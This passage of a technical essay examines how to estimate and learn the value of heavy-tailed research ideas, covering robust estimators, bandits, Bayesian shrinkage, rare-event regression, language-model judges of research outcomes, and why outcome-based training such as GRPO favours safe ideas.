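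Judged by size of error, an estimate of zero from the truncated mean or median-of-means is no worse than an estimate of 4. But someone choosing between safe and bold ideas needs to know whether the bold idea's mean is above 1, and an estimate of zero gives the wrong answer. More data fixes this only slowly. After 1,000 trials, the sample mean ranks the two kinds correctly 93% of the time, but median-of-means still gives zero more than 90% of the time. The guarantees for these estimators measure error against the standard deviation, which for the bold idea is ten times the mean. Median-of-means can therefore give zero and still meet its guarantee, which allows an error of about 6 after 1,000 trials.

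Catoni's estimator does better here, but its estimate depends only weakly on the size of a success. If the one success had paid 2,000 instead of 200, the sample mean would have risen from 4 to 40, while Catoni's estimate, with the same settings, would have risen only from 2.8 to about 8.

When the variance is infinite, the error of robust methods also shrinks slowly as trials are added. Lugosi and Mendelson show that median-of-means has an error of order $n^{-\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$, up to a factor for the confidence level, and that no estimator can improve on this rate across all distributions with the same moment of order $1+\varepsilon$. As $1+\varepsilon$ approaches α, the rate approaches $n^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$, the same as for the sample mean. Robust methods instead reduce the risk of an occasional wild estimate.

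### Choosing while learning

Bubeck and colleagues used these estimators for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options and learns about an option only by trying it. In research, the options would be kinds of ideas. The agent aims for low regret, which is the total expected payoff it loses by not always choosing the best option.

A standard strategy is to add a margin for uncertainty to each option's estimated mean and choose the option with the highest total. The margin shrinks as the agent tries an option, so one with few trials gets the benefit of the doubt. Bubeck and colleagues replaced the sample mean with a robust estimator and used the margin

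$$v^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}\left(\frac{c\log t^2}{s}\right)^{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)},$$

where $t$ is the current round, $s$ the number of trials of that option, $v$ a bound on the moment and $c$ a constant that depends on the estimator.

If the variance is finite, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as it does when payoffs have a ceiling. It is also proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in mean between the best option and a worse one. If the variance is infinite, regret still grows logarithmically, but the factor becomes $1/\Delta^{1/\varepsilon}$. At ε = 0.5, halving Δ quadruples the regret instead of doubling it. Bubeck and colleagues prove that no strategy can avoid this dependence on Δ, using options that usually pay nothing and rarely pay a large sum. With ε = 1 and Δ = 0.1, for instance, one option pays 5 with probability 4% and the other pays the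 same amount with probability 2%.

These results are encouraging in theory because the agent eventually finds the better kind of idea despite the heavy tail, but the constants in the bounds are large. For the safe and bold ideas, with a variance bound of 396, the guaranteed upper limit on loss with Catoni's estimator is higher than the loss from always choosing the safe idea until about 33,000 rounds. Actual performance may be much better than this worst-case bound, but few research programmes can run that many experiments.

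The agent also has to know a bound on the moment in advance. *Bandit algorithms* (2020) describes a strategy that works without knowing whether the tails are heavy, though its regret grows slightly faster than logarithmically. Both strategies depend heavily on a margin for uncertainty, which keeps the agent trying an option after a run of failures. A learner that uses a robust estimator without such a margin is still cautious about extreme results, but it may give up on a good option too early.

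### Noise and value

A robust estimator reduces the influence of outliers. This is right when the outlier is noise, such as a training run that scores unusually well because of a lucky random seed, but wrong when an idea really does save a hundred times the compute, because the learner is trying to find such ideas.

Wang and Burke (2019), in *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data*, encountered this difference at eBay. The top 1% of buyers in their data accounted for 28% of spending, and the fitted tail index was between 1 and 2. eBay runs A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of customers and compare the results. Even with two million customers in each group, a test could reliably detect a change in average spending only if it was at least 7.5%, and Wang and Burke expected most changes to be smaller.

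Capping each customer's spending at a high percentile made the estimates much more precise. But Wang and Burke point out that the biggest spenders are real customers, and a cap gives someone who spends a thousand dollars the same weight as someone who spends over a million. In their simulations, the best cap rose with the sample size and the true effect size. This makes sense because variance is less of a problem in a larger sample, and a larger effect often shows up in the tail, where a cap removes it.

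Repeating an experiment helps distinguish a real improvement from a lucky seed, because only the real improvement is likely to recur. But repetition won't catch an error that raises the score every time, such as when early implementations in Si and colleagues' system gave a model access to the text it was supposed to predict. Someone has to inspect the code to find that sort of error.

Another approach is to model the tail instead of cutting it off. *Scalable Semiparametric Inference for the Means of Heavy-tailed Distributions* makes few assumptions about ordinary values and fits a parametric model to the extreme ones. This keeps information about how large the extreme values are, but the estimated mean then depends on the fitted tail, which is hard to estimate from so few AI breakthroughs.

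### Shrinkage under a fat-tailed prior

Bayesian shrinkage treats large results differently from the robust estimators. It starts with a prior, a distribution of how valuable ideas tend to be before anyone tests them, and combines it with the measured result. The estimate is the posterior mean, the average true value of ideas that would produce such a measurement. This estimate usually lies between the measurement and the prior's average, so statisticians say the method "shrinks" the measurement toward that average.

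*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the prior's tail matters. The paper uses a prior similar to one estimated from tests on Microsoft's Bing search engine, where a few outlier ideas supplied a large share of the gains. This prior has a tail index of about 1.3, and most ideas have effects close to zero. Measurement errors are normally distributed, with a standard error of 0.0224%, typical of a Bing test with 20 million users. For comparison, the paper also considers a normal prior whose mean and variance roughly match the Bing data.

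Under the normal prior, every measurement keeps the same fraction of its distance from the prior's average:

$$\frac{0.0182^2}{0.0182^2+0.0224^2}\approx 0.40,$$

where 0.0182 is the prior's standard deviation. The fat-tailed prior treats small and large results differently. The table compares them, with the fat-tailed estimates from the thresholds that Azevedo and colleagues report and the normal ones from the formula.

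| Measured gain | Estimate, fat-tailed prior | Estimate, normal prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | 0 | 0.003% |
| 0.054% | 0.010% | 0.021% |
| 0.081% | 0.050% | 0.031% |

A measured gain of 0.054% is 2.39 standard errors above zero, which most researchers would call statistically significant, but under the fat-tailed prior the estimated true gain is less than a fifth of that. Most true effects are near zero, so a moderately good result is probably luck. When the measured gain is 0.081%, the estimate is more than 60% of it, because luck rarely produces a result that large and the prior allows for ideas that good.

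Tweedie's formula, from the same overview, explains why the largest results hardly shrink. The posterior mean equals the measurement plus the squared standard error times the slope of the log density of measurements. With a power-law tail of index α, that slope is about $-(\alpha+1)/x$ at a large measurement $x$, so the downward adjustment gets smaller as $x$ grows. A measured gain of 0.15% would shrink only to about 0.14%, compared with 0.06% under the normal prior. *Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (2026) gets a similar pattern from a prior that mixes several normal distributions, which makes the calculation easier. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that the tail of the prior also affects how many ideas are worth testing.

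For research ideas this seems a better starting point than truncation, because it reduces noise without assuming that large successes are noise. But it mainly helps with judging an idea after a test. It can't make up for the lack of successes in a sample of 50 failures, although a prior on the success rate can keep the learner from overreacting to those failures. Suppose experience with similar kinds of ideas suggests a success rate of 1% and deserves as much weight as 100 trials. After 50 failures the estimated rate is 1/150, or 0.67%. If the learner also knows that a success is worth 200, the estimated average value of a bold idea is still 1.33, more than the safe idea's 1.

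The difficult part is getting the prior. Large internet companies can estimate one from thousands of earlier tests of similar features. A laboratory considering a new architecture has few comparable cases, and a normal prior chosen for convenience would shrink the results that matter most.

### Logarithms and ranks

A simpler way to steady the estimates is to take the logarithm of each payoff before averaging. Suppose an idea's payoff is a compute multiplier that follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1. Its logarithm then has a mean and standard deviation of 1/α, so 100 trials give a relative standard error of 10%. At α = 1.5, the average of the raw multipliers has an infinite standard error however many trials there are.

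A learner trained on logarithms estimates the mean logarithm of the multiplier rather than its mean. At α = 1.5, the heavy-tailed kind of idea has a mean multiplier of 3 and a mean logarithm of 0.67. A safe idea that always gives a multiplier of 2 has a logarithm of 0.69. The heavy-tailed kind is worth 50% more on average, so it is the better choice if the aim is to maximise the average multiplier. But the learner would come to rank the safe idea higher, and more data would only make that ranking more certain.

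Failures in the running example are worth zero, so one has to add 1 to every value before taking the logarithm. The safe idea then scores 0.69 and the bold idea 0.053 on average, so the bold idea's average goes from twice the safe idea's to about a thirteenth of it. The transformation also doesn't make the bold idea's average easier to estimate in relative terms. Its successes are all the same size, so a relative standard error of 10% still takes 9,900 trials.

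Ranks go further and remove size altogether. The best of ten ideas gets the same rank whether it beats the second best by 1% or by a factor of a thousand, so no outlier can dominate the average and the units of measurement no longer matter. A judge trained on pairs of ideas, like the one Mule and colleagues built, learns from ranks when its only label is which method scored higher. When one safe idea is compared with one bold idea, the safe one wins 99% of the time, so a judge that always picked it would have a pairwise accuracy of 99%, but a laboratory that followed its advice would get half the average payoff.

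## Few breakthroughs to learn from, and the commoner signals used instead

A learner can look for traits that go with success, such as which bottleneck an idea addresses or how far it departs from an existing method, instead of averaging the results of each kind of idea separately. What it learns from one kind of idea then helps it judge others. But it still needs successes to learn from, and if 1% of ideas are breakthroughs, a record of 1,000 tested ideas contains only about ten breakthroughs.

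### Why the number of successes matters

Suppose a learner wants to know whether breakthroughs score higher than other ideas on some trait. It compares the average score of $n_1$ breakthroughs with that of $n_0$ other ideas. If the scores have standard deviation $s$ in both groups, the standard error of the difference is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}}.$$

With 10 breakthroughs and 990 failures, this is 0.318$s$. Adding a million more failures lowers it by half a percent, to 0.316$s$, while adding ten more breakthroughs lowers it to 0.226$s$. Discarding all but 50 of the original 990 failures raises it only to 0.346$s$.

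The same is true of logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several traits. Each observation adds information in proportion to $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the probability of the event. When events are rare, this is nearly $\pi$, so the total information is roughly proportional to the number of events. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proves that the variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of events, however many nonevents there are. It also shows that discarding most of the nonevents may not reduce precision, and that duplicating events to balance the data can make the estimates worse.

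*Optimal Subsampling for Large Sample Logistic Regression* (2017) includes an extreme case, a simulated dataset with a million observations and two events. The regression produced no estimate in 110 of 1,000 random resamples. A resample of a million observations misses both events about 13.5% of the time, and the regression can't be estimated without any events.

Political scientists who study wars and coups also have few cases to learn from. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, warn that logistic regression can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events, and they recommend corrections. One way to understand the bias is that a small sample rarely shows the full range of successes. Ten breakthroughs probably won't include the unusual ones, while 990 failures cover most of the common ways to fail. The learner therefore tends to draw the boundary too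 close to the typical success and dismiss ideas just outside it.

In a companion paper, *Explaining Rare Events in International Relations* (2001), King and Zeng complain that researchers worried about having too few events collected huge datasets with few, poorly measured explanatory variables. For research ideas, this suggests that recording more about each success, such as what its inventors knew and had already tried, may help more than adding thousands of failures.

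More detail also makes coincidences more likely. If 10,000 irrelevant traits are each present in half of all ideas, about ten of them will appear in all ten breakthroughs by chance (10,000/2¹⁰ ≈ 9.8). With 20 breakthroughs, the expected number falls to 0.01. If some combination of traits separates the successes from the failures perfectly, ordinary logistic regression has no finite estimate. Statistical Horizons' *logistic regression for rare events* recommends a penalised version that avoids this with almost no extra computation. The penalty keeps the estimates reasonable, but the learner still can't tell from them which of the ten traits matters.

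### Changing targets and hindsight

These calculations assume that every success comes from one fixed relationship between traits and outcomes, but breakthroughs change that relationship. Once the Transformer had replaced the LSTM, a clever improvement to LSTMs was worth much less, and a form of attention that needed less compute was worth much more. The Chinchilla rule made training text more valuable relative to model size, which presumably made ideas for getting more text more valuable too. A learner trained on the past ten years of breakthroughs therefore learns partly what used to work, and ten breakthroughs give it less information than ten independent examples would.

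Hindsight is a further problem because people usually describe a famous idea after they know it worked. They present the version that survived, leave out the false starts and justify the idea with explanations that may have come later. A judge trained on such descriptions might learn to recognise confident, polished accounts instead of promising proposals.

A language model's training data may also include the outcome. If someone asks a current model whether a translation system built only on attention is worth trying, a good answer mainly shows that the training data covered the Transformer. Testing only on ideas newer than the training data avoids this problem but excludes almost every known breakthrough.

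### The value of imperfect judgment

With so few examples, a judge of breakthroughs will make many mistakes, but it can still be very useful. Suppose 1% of 10,000 ideas are breakthroughs. The judge flags 80% of the breakthroughs (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the other ideas (its false-alarm rate). It therefore flags 80 breakthroughs and 495 other ideas, and the share of flagged ideas that are breakthroughs is

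$$\frac{80}{80+495}\approx 14\%.$$

So 86% of the ideas the judge recommends will not be breakthroughs. Someone who tried the first five recommendations would have nearly an even chance of finding no breakthrough and might well conclude the judge was useless. But the 14% success rate among recommended ideas is 14 times the base rate of 1%. A laboratory that tested only the recommended ideas would find 80% of the breakthroughs with less than 6% of the experiments.

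If each breakthrough is worth 200 and every other idea nothing, as in the earlier example of bold ideas, the flagged ideas average about 28 each, compared with 2 for an unselected bold idea and 1 for a safe one. Even with a poor judge that catches only 20% of the breakthroughs and wrongly flags 10% of the other ideas, the flagged ideas average about 4, twice the value of an unselected bold idea.

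False alarms matter more here than missed breakthroughs, because ordinary ideas outnumber breakthroughs 99 to 1 and even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. Raising the sensitivity from 80% to 100% would increase the share of breakthroughs among the flagged ideas only from 14% to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would increase that share from 14% to 45%.

Sensitivity also treats all breakthroughs as equal, which is misleading if their payoffs have a heavy tail. Suppose the payoffs of the 100 breakthroughs follow the 80/20 rule. A judge that misses the 20 largest breakthroughs captures a fifth of the total value, while one that misses the 20 smallest captures about 97%, even though both have a sensitivity of 80%.

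It is also hard to measure how good a judge is. If a judge flags eight of ten known breakthroughs, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 44% to 97%. Finding those ten breakthroughs by testing 1,000 ideas would cost more than $600,000 at the cost per experiment that Lin and colleagues calculated.

### Learning from commoner signals

Researchers have therefore trained and tested judges on outcomes that are much more common than breakthroughs. The outcomes differ between studies, but in four of them a model chooses between two options, then chooses again with the order reversed. Its answer counts as correct only if it chooses correctly both times. A model that guesses independently each time scores 25% on average, and one that guesses once and then picks the same option again scores 50%.

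*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used benchmark results from conference papers. Each example gives a research goal and describes two methods that the same paper compared on at least three benchmarks. The winner is the method that did better on most of them. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a search tool that could find only papers published before June 2024. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one method published after that date. The fine-tuned system picked the winner 77% of the time, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning.

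Twenty-five researchers also judged 45 of the pairs, with five people on each topic. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, and the system was right 64.4% of the time. The difference is only seven pairs, but the results suggest that the task is hard for people too.

The most relevant test, by Wen and colleagues, compared unpublished ideas with their baselines. Researchers had spent an average of about 103 hours implementing each idea. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%), but the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 78%, so the result is compatible with guessing. If most of the new ideas failed, a judge could also do well by usually favoring the baseline.

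The leaderboard judge that Mule and colleagues built scored 77.1% on its main test. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, it scored only 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. Some of the drop may come from near ties, because this test had no minimum difference between the two scores in a pair. On the test set from Wen and colleagues, the same model scored 63.4%, and a version trained to reason before answering scored 67.5%. Both are well above the 51.4% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning but below the fine-tuned system's 77%.

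Citations supply far more data. Tong and colleagues built 720,341 training pairs from papers in the same subfield and period, 83% of them in physics. They rewarded a model for predicting which paper in each pair had more citations. Their most accurate model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training, and 1,000 pairs are too few to tell which of the two is better. The trained model did equally well on papers from 2025, after the training period. But it judged papers from their titles and abstracts, and abstracts usually describe results, so the test partly measures judgment of finished work.

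They then used a smaller version of this judge to train a model that proposes ideas. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, but three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when a language model without citation training supplied the reward, so the citations account for only part of the improvement.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, studied an earlier choice, which research step to take next. They gave eight language models the goal and results of a recent machine-learning project and two possible next steps, one recommended by the project's authors and one taken from a similar paper. The test had 80 such pairs from 19 papers, and the models saw each pair in both orders. Depending on the model, they chose the authors' step both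 times for 45.0% to 67.5% of the pairs, and the other step both times for 15.0% to 36.2%. In a small pilot, ten people picked the authors' step 61.1% of the time, but they saw each pair in only one order, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Agreeing with the authors' choice is not in itself evidence of good judgment, since the other option may have been better. Trehan and Chopra acknowledge this and avoid calling the authors' choice correct. They also found that always picking the option whose text was more similar to the project's description would match the authors' choice 80% of the time, more often than any of the eight models did.

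| Study | What the model had to predict or choose | Test pairs | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Which method wins on most benchmarks | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| Mule and colleagues | Which method scores higher on a leaderboard | 869 | 77.1% |
| Tong and colleagues | Which paper has more citations | 1,000 | 82.7% |
| Trehan and Chopra | Which next step to pursue, compared with the authors' choice | 80 | 67.5% |

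Ratings by researchers are easier to collect than experimental results, but they seem to be a worse guide to value. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one idea, and compared reviewers' scores from before and after the work was done. The two sets of scores were weakly correlated on most measures. Ideas written by a language model lost an average of 1.0 to 2.0 points out of 10, depending on the measure, while human ideas lost at most 0.6.

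Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on the ratings that two doctoral researchers and three language models gave to the same 2,000 ideas. A model trained on the second researcher's ratings ranked pairs of ideas in the same order as that researcher 80% of the time. A model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings matched the researcher's order only 46% of the time. A model can therefore learn one person's taste well without learning which ideas work, though that is enough for a tool that suggests ideas to that person.

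### What pairwise accuracy hides

The accuracy figures in these studies reveal very little about breakthroughs. If 1% of ideas are breakthroughs, the chance that a random pair contains exactly one is

$$2\times 0.01\times 0.99\approx 2\%.$$

A judge that guesses on those pairs gets half of them wrong, which makes its overall accuracy only about one percentage point lower than if it got them all right. If it is right on 77% of the other pairs, its overall accuracy is 77.5% when it always picks the breakthrough, 76.5% when it guesses and 75.5% when it always picks the wrong idea.

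Sampling error is larger than these differences. An accuracy of 77% has a standard error of about 1.4 points with 869 test pairs, as in the leaderboard study, and about 1.1 points with 1,585. If 1% of ideas were breakthroughs, random test sets of those sizes would contain about 17 and 31 pairs that include one.

Yet most of what a laboratory stands to gain or lose depends on those few pairs. Suppose a breakthrough is worth 200 and the values of all other ideas are spread evenly between 0 and 2. On average, choosing the worse of two ordinary ideas then loses 0.67, while choosing an ordinary idea over a breakthrough loses 199. The 2% of pairs that contain a breakthrough account for about 86% of the total at stake.

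With these payoffs, a less accurate judge can easily be more valuable. A judge that is always right about ordinary ideas but guesses about breakthroughs is right on 99% of pairs, yet loses about 2.0 per choice compared with perfect judgment. One that guesses about ordinary ideas but always recognises a breakthrough is right on only 51% of pairs and loses 0.33. Weighting each pair by its difference in payoff would score the second judge higher, but a handful of very large payoffs would then determine the result.

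The number of pairs can also overstate the evidence. A leaderboard with one outstanding method and 19 ordinary ones contains 19 pairs in which the outstanding method wins, all reflecting the same success. A judge could get many pairs right by learning to recognise one famous method. Mule and colleagues drew their 11,488 pairs from about 3,600 ideas.

Training on pairs of papers, like testing on them, ignores how much the papers differ in impact. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact by its total expected citations, but the reward for a correct prediction is 1 however much the two papers' citations differ.

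### Do ordinary ideas teach judgment about exceptional ones?

Training on common outcomes helps find breakthroughs only if the same judgment applies to both. This is plausible mainly because large and small successes probably share some causes. An idea is more likely to work if it addresses a real bottleneck, its mathematics is sound and it runs efficiently on existing hardware, whether the gain is 2% or a hundredfold. A judge that learned only to reject ideas with obvious flaws would already reduce false alarms, which are the main reason so few flagged ideas turn out to be breakthroughs.

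Statisticians have a model for this assumption. Suppose each idea ends as a failure (0), a modest gain (1) or a breakthrough (2). The proportional odds model assumes that

$$\log\frac{P(Y\ge k)}{P(Y<k)} = a_k + b\,x,$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $k$ is 1 or 2 and $x$ is some trait of the idea. The starting level $a_k$ differs between modest gains and breakthroughs, but the effect $b$ of the trait is the same for both. The learner can therefore estimate $b$ mostly from modest gains and needs breakthroughs only to estimate how rare they are.

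Counting modest gains as successes can make estimates much more precise. If 1,000 ideas include 10 breakthroughs and 190 modest gains, comparing all 200 successes with the 800 failures gives a standard error a quarter as large as comparing the 10 breakthroughs with the other 990 ideas.

If the assumption is wrong, however, the estimate is precise but biased. *Predicting Rare Events by Shrinking Towards Proportional Odds* (2023) describes a method that lets the effect differ between levels but pulls the estimates towards a common value. This helps when the effects are similar. If they have opposite signs, a few breakthroughs may not be enough to outweigh the many modest gains.

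Language models may also need fewer examples than a learner starting from nothing, because they were already trained on much of the research literature. In tests by Wen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 did no better than guessing without fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on 6,000 pairs was enough to raise its accuracy to 77%. GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in 2021, improved only from 45.0% to 53.7% with the same pairs. Wen and colleagues suspect that the newer model benefited from both better reasoning and more recent knowledge. If so, much of the useful information was already in the model before fine-tuning, possibly including lessons from past breakthroughs. The comparison is also consistent with the worry that research judgment goes out of date.

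Common outcomes also arrive quickly and in large numbers, so a learner can find and correct its mistakes. There is some evidence that what it learns carries over to other subjects. When Tong and colleagues trained their most accurate model only on computer science papers, its accuracy on physics papers rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, compared with 81.2% after training on all fields. For their largest model, with 32 billion parameters, nearly all of the improvement carried over. Its accuracy on physics papers rose from 60.3% to 79.1%, compared with 79.4% after training on all fields. But transfer between fields may be easier than transfer from modest successes to very large ones.

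Skill at predicting modest gains may not transfer to predicting breakthroughs, because some traits of an idea probably make one more likely and the other less likely. Suppose 30% of conventional ideas bring at least a modest gain but only 0.5% are breakthroughs, while only 10% of unconventional ideas bring any gain but 2% are breakthroughs. If a modest gain is worth 1 and a breakthrough 200, conventional ideas are worth 1.3 on average and unconventional ones 4.1. A learner trained to predict whether an idea brings any gain would learn to avoid unconventional ideas, and more data would make it more confident. These numbers are invented, but citations to novel papers show a similar pattern, with more big successes and more failures.

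Scale could cause a similar mismatch. A judge trained on small-scale experiments learns which ideas help small models, and an idea whose advantage grows with compute, as the Transformer's seems to, can look ordinary in that data. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which relies on citations, may similarly miss papers that attract little attention at first but become influential later.

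Current judges don't seem to be biased against novelty as such. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest hundreds of features that their system might rely on, then checked the system's accuracy with and without each one. The system was right 81.6% of the time when the winning idea focused more on novel conceptual frameworks and 61.2% of the time when it didn't, which suggests, if anything, a preference for novel ideas. But the pairs of ideas come from published papers, where a new method usually appears because it beat the older ones, so the preference might not hold in a sample that included all the failures.

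The best evidence would be a judge's accuracy at different sizes of payoff. Of the four studies, only the one by Mule and colleagues reports anything close to this. They grouped pairs by the difference in score, measured in standard deviations of that leaderboard's scores. Their best model was right on 70.9% of pairs about one standard deviation apart, 85.6% at two and 84.6% at three, so larger differences were easier to predict, at least up to a point. GPT-5 did no better on larger differences, with accuracies of 61.9%, 61.3% and 56.0%.

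This is mildly encouraging, but a large difference in score doesn't necessarily indicate a breakthrough. The winner may be exceptional or the loser unusually bad, and the figures don't separate the two. The group with the largest differences had only 91 pairs, and most of the trained models favoured newer ideas there, perhaps because newer methods usually do win by a lot.

Measuring differences in standard deviations also hides the most extreme successes, because an extreme result increases the standard deviation itself. A method that beats nine equal rivals is about 3.3 standard deviations ahead of them whether it is slightly better or a thousand times better. With 19 equal rivals, it is about 4.6 ahead, which is beyond the widest group, so such a pair would apparently not be in the dataset.

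Tong and colleagues come closer to having the necessary data. Their main test requires a difference of at least 32 citations and 50% between the papers being compared, and they checked that the sample matched the full range of citation differences. They don't report accuracy for each part of that range, which would be easy to calculate and would show whether the judge can identify the most cited papers or only separate moderately cited papers from rarely cited ones.

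A direct test would have a frozen judge score every idea a laboratory tries, including the failures, and later check how many of the breakthroughs it had flagged. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 80% from one of 50% takes roughly 20 breakthroughs. If 1% of ideas are breakthroughs, that means testing about 2,000 ideas, which would cost around $1.3 million at the price of Lin and colleagues' experiments. A large laboratory could afford this if a breakthrough is defined as a result in the best 1% of small-scale experiments. Collecting 20 innovations as important as the Transformer would probably take decades.

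## Why training on outcomes favours safe ideas

An average-reward objective is neutral to risk. If a model in the running example proposes a bold idea (worth 2 on average) with probability $q$ and otherwise a safe one (worth 1), its expected reward is

$$2q + (1-q) = 1+q,$$

which is highest when every idea is bold. Training with exact averages would therefore make the model bolder, so a tilt towards safe ideas must have some other cause.

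A learner trained on a risk-neutral objective can still become risk-averse. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes five agents that learned to choose between a certain payoff and a risky one. Four had a built-in attitude to risk, and the fifth was meant to be neutral but came out slightly risk-averse. Training on research outcomes adds several stronger causes of risk aversion, which call for different remedies.

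| Cause | Does it need a heavy tail? | Does more data remove it? | What would reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early failures end the sampling | No, but high variance makes it worse | Only if the data include more bold trials | A margin for uncertainty |
| Many groups contain no success | No, only rare successes | Yes | Larger groups |
| The reward compresses large payoffs | No, but much of the value must lie in large payoffs | Larger groups help with GRPO's division, but not with caps or labels | A reward proportional to the payoff |
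| Failed implementations score zero | No | No | Better implementation, or the baseline's score for failures |
| Training targets the average, but only the best result is kept | No, only variation | No | A best-of-k objective |

### Early failures end the sampling

A learner that repeats what worked and avoids what failed stops testing the options it underrates, so it doesn't discover that they are better than it thought. It does correct its overestimates, because it keeps testing those options. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on one again, even a cold one. They argue that it biases learning against risky and new options.

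Suppose 1,000 learners know that safe ideas have a payoff of 1. Each learner tests 50 bold ideas, then always picks the kind of idea with the higher average payoff so far. About 605 of them see no success in the first 50 trials, so they estimate the payoff of bold ideas as zero. They then switch to safe ideas and never revise that estimate, because results from safe ideas don't affect it.

Another 306 learners see exactly one success, which gives them an estimate of 4. That estimate falls with every failure. If no second success has come by trial 201, it drops below 1 and the learner gives up bold ideas. This happens to about 67 of them, and later runs of failures lead about 29 more learners to give up. In all, about 700 of the 1,000 permanently abandon the better kind of idea. The other 300 keep testing bold ideas, and their estimates settle near 2. The average estimate across all 1,000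 learners falls from 2 after the first 50 trials to about 0.7 at the end.

The bias arises even if a learner never gives up completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that for any payoff distribution with a finite mean, the final average is too low in expectation whenever a better start leads to a larger second sample. For example, a laboratory might test 50 bold ideas, then 500 more if any succeeded but only 50 more if none did. Its final estimate would average 1.5 instead of the true value of 2, because the first 50 ideas make up half of the final sample after a bad start but only an eleventh after a good one.

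Learners can underestimate risky options even when payoffs have no heavy tail. In Denrell's main example, payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and the learner takes ten more samples after a positive start but only one more after a negative start. The expected final average is −0.141 when the standard deviation is 1, and −0.705 when it is 5. Higher variance increases the bias, so bold ideas are underestimated more than safe ones.

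Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, who allow for the size of their samples. Their beliefs are right on average, but in one simulation 57.7% of them ended up with estimates below the average of their prior. The overestimates were fewer but larger. Most laboratories in a field could therefore be too pessimistic about risky work even if they all reasoned correctly.

Occasional random choices help an algorithm discover that a risky option is better, but slowly. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) studies ε-greedy, a common algorithm that usually picks the option with the best average so far and sometimes picks at random. In one example, the algorithm chooses between a certain payoff of 0 and a gamble that pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. When the random choices become rarer at a suitable rate, the probability of choosing the certain payoff approaches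 1, although the two options are worth the same on average. If the risky option is better, the algorithm eventually finds it, but in the paper's simulations it favoured the safe option for a long time first.

In the running example, a learner that gave up on bold ideas after 50 failures and then chose at random 10% of the time would try bold ideas in 5% of its later trials. It would need about 19,000 more trials to reach 1,000 bold ones, the point at which the sample mean usually ranks safe and bold ideas correctly. Those trials would cost about $12 million at the cost per experiment that Lin and colleagues calculated.

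Haupt and Narayanan examined two corrections. The first adds the margin for uncertainty that bandit strategies use, and it makes the algorithm risk-neutral again. The second divides each payoff by the square root of the probability of choosing that option, which gives more weight to results from options the algorithm was unlikely to choose. This restores neutrality in simple cases with two options and enough exploration. Dividing by the probability itself would give unbiased estimates, but in simulations it made the algorithm risk-seeking.

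Denrell and March point out that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning also weakens the hot stove effect, but it makes the learner persist longer with options that really are bad.

### Groups without a success

A generator faces a similar problem because it learns only from its own proposals. If half the proposals in each group of 64 are bold, about 27% of groups contain a bold success, compared with about 3% if only 5% of proposals are bold. As the model proposes fewer bold ideas, it gets fewer of the successes that could train it to propose more.

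Even when all 64 proposals are bold, 53% of groups contain no success, because $0.99^{64}\approx 0.53$. Every reward in such a group is zero, so GRPO doesn't change the model. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call these silent groups. For rewards of 0 or 1, they give the probability of a silent group as

$$p^G+(1-p)^G,$$

where $p$ is the success rate and $G$ the group size. They applied this to about 215,000 mathematics problems for which a model's success rates were known. With groups of eight, 44% of the groups would be silent.

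A silent group wastes computation, but it doesn't favour safe ideas. A mixed group can. Suppose a group has 32 safe and 32 bold attempts, and $s$ of the bold ones succeed. Leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation for now, so that each attempt's score, called its advantage, is just its reward minus the group's mean. Adding up the advantages of the bold attempts and dividing by 64 gives the push towards bold ideas:

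$$\frac{1}{64}\left(200s-32\cdot\frac{200s+32}{64}\right)=\frac{100s-16}{64}.$$

About 72% of groups have no success, and the push is then −0.25, away from bold ideas. With one success it is +1.31. The average number of successes is 0.32, so the average push is +0.25. Most updates go in the wrong direction, but the updates from groups with a success are large enough to outweigh them.

Missing rare successes therefore makes learning slow and erratic without changing its average direction. It creates a lasting bias toward safe ideas only if the model stops sampling bold ideas after early failures, or if something in the training shrinks the large updates from rare successes. Larger groups reduce the problem, since only about 8% of groups of 256 bold ideas would contain no successes.

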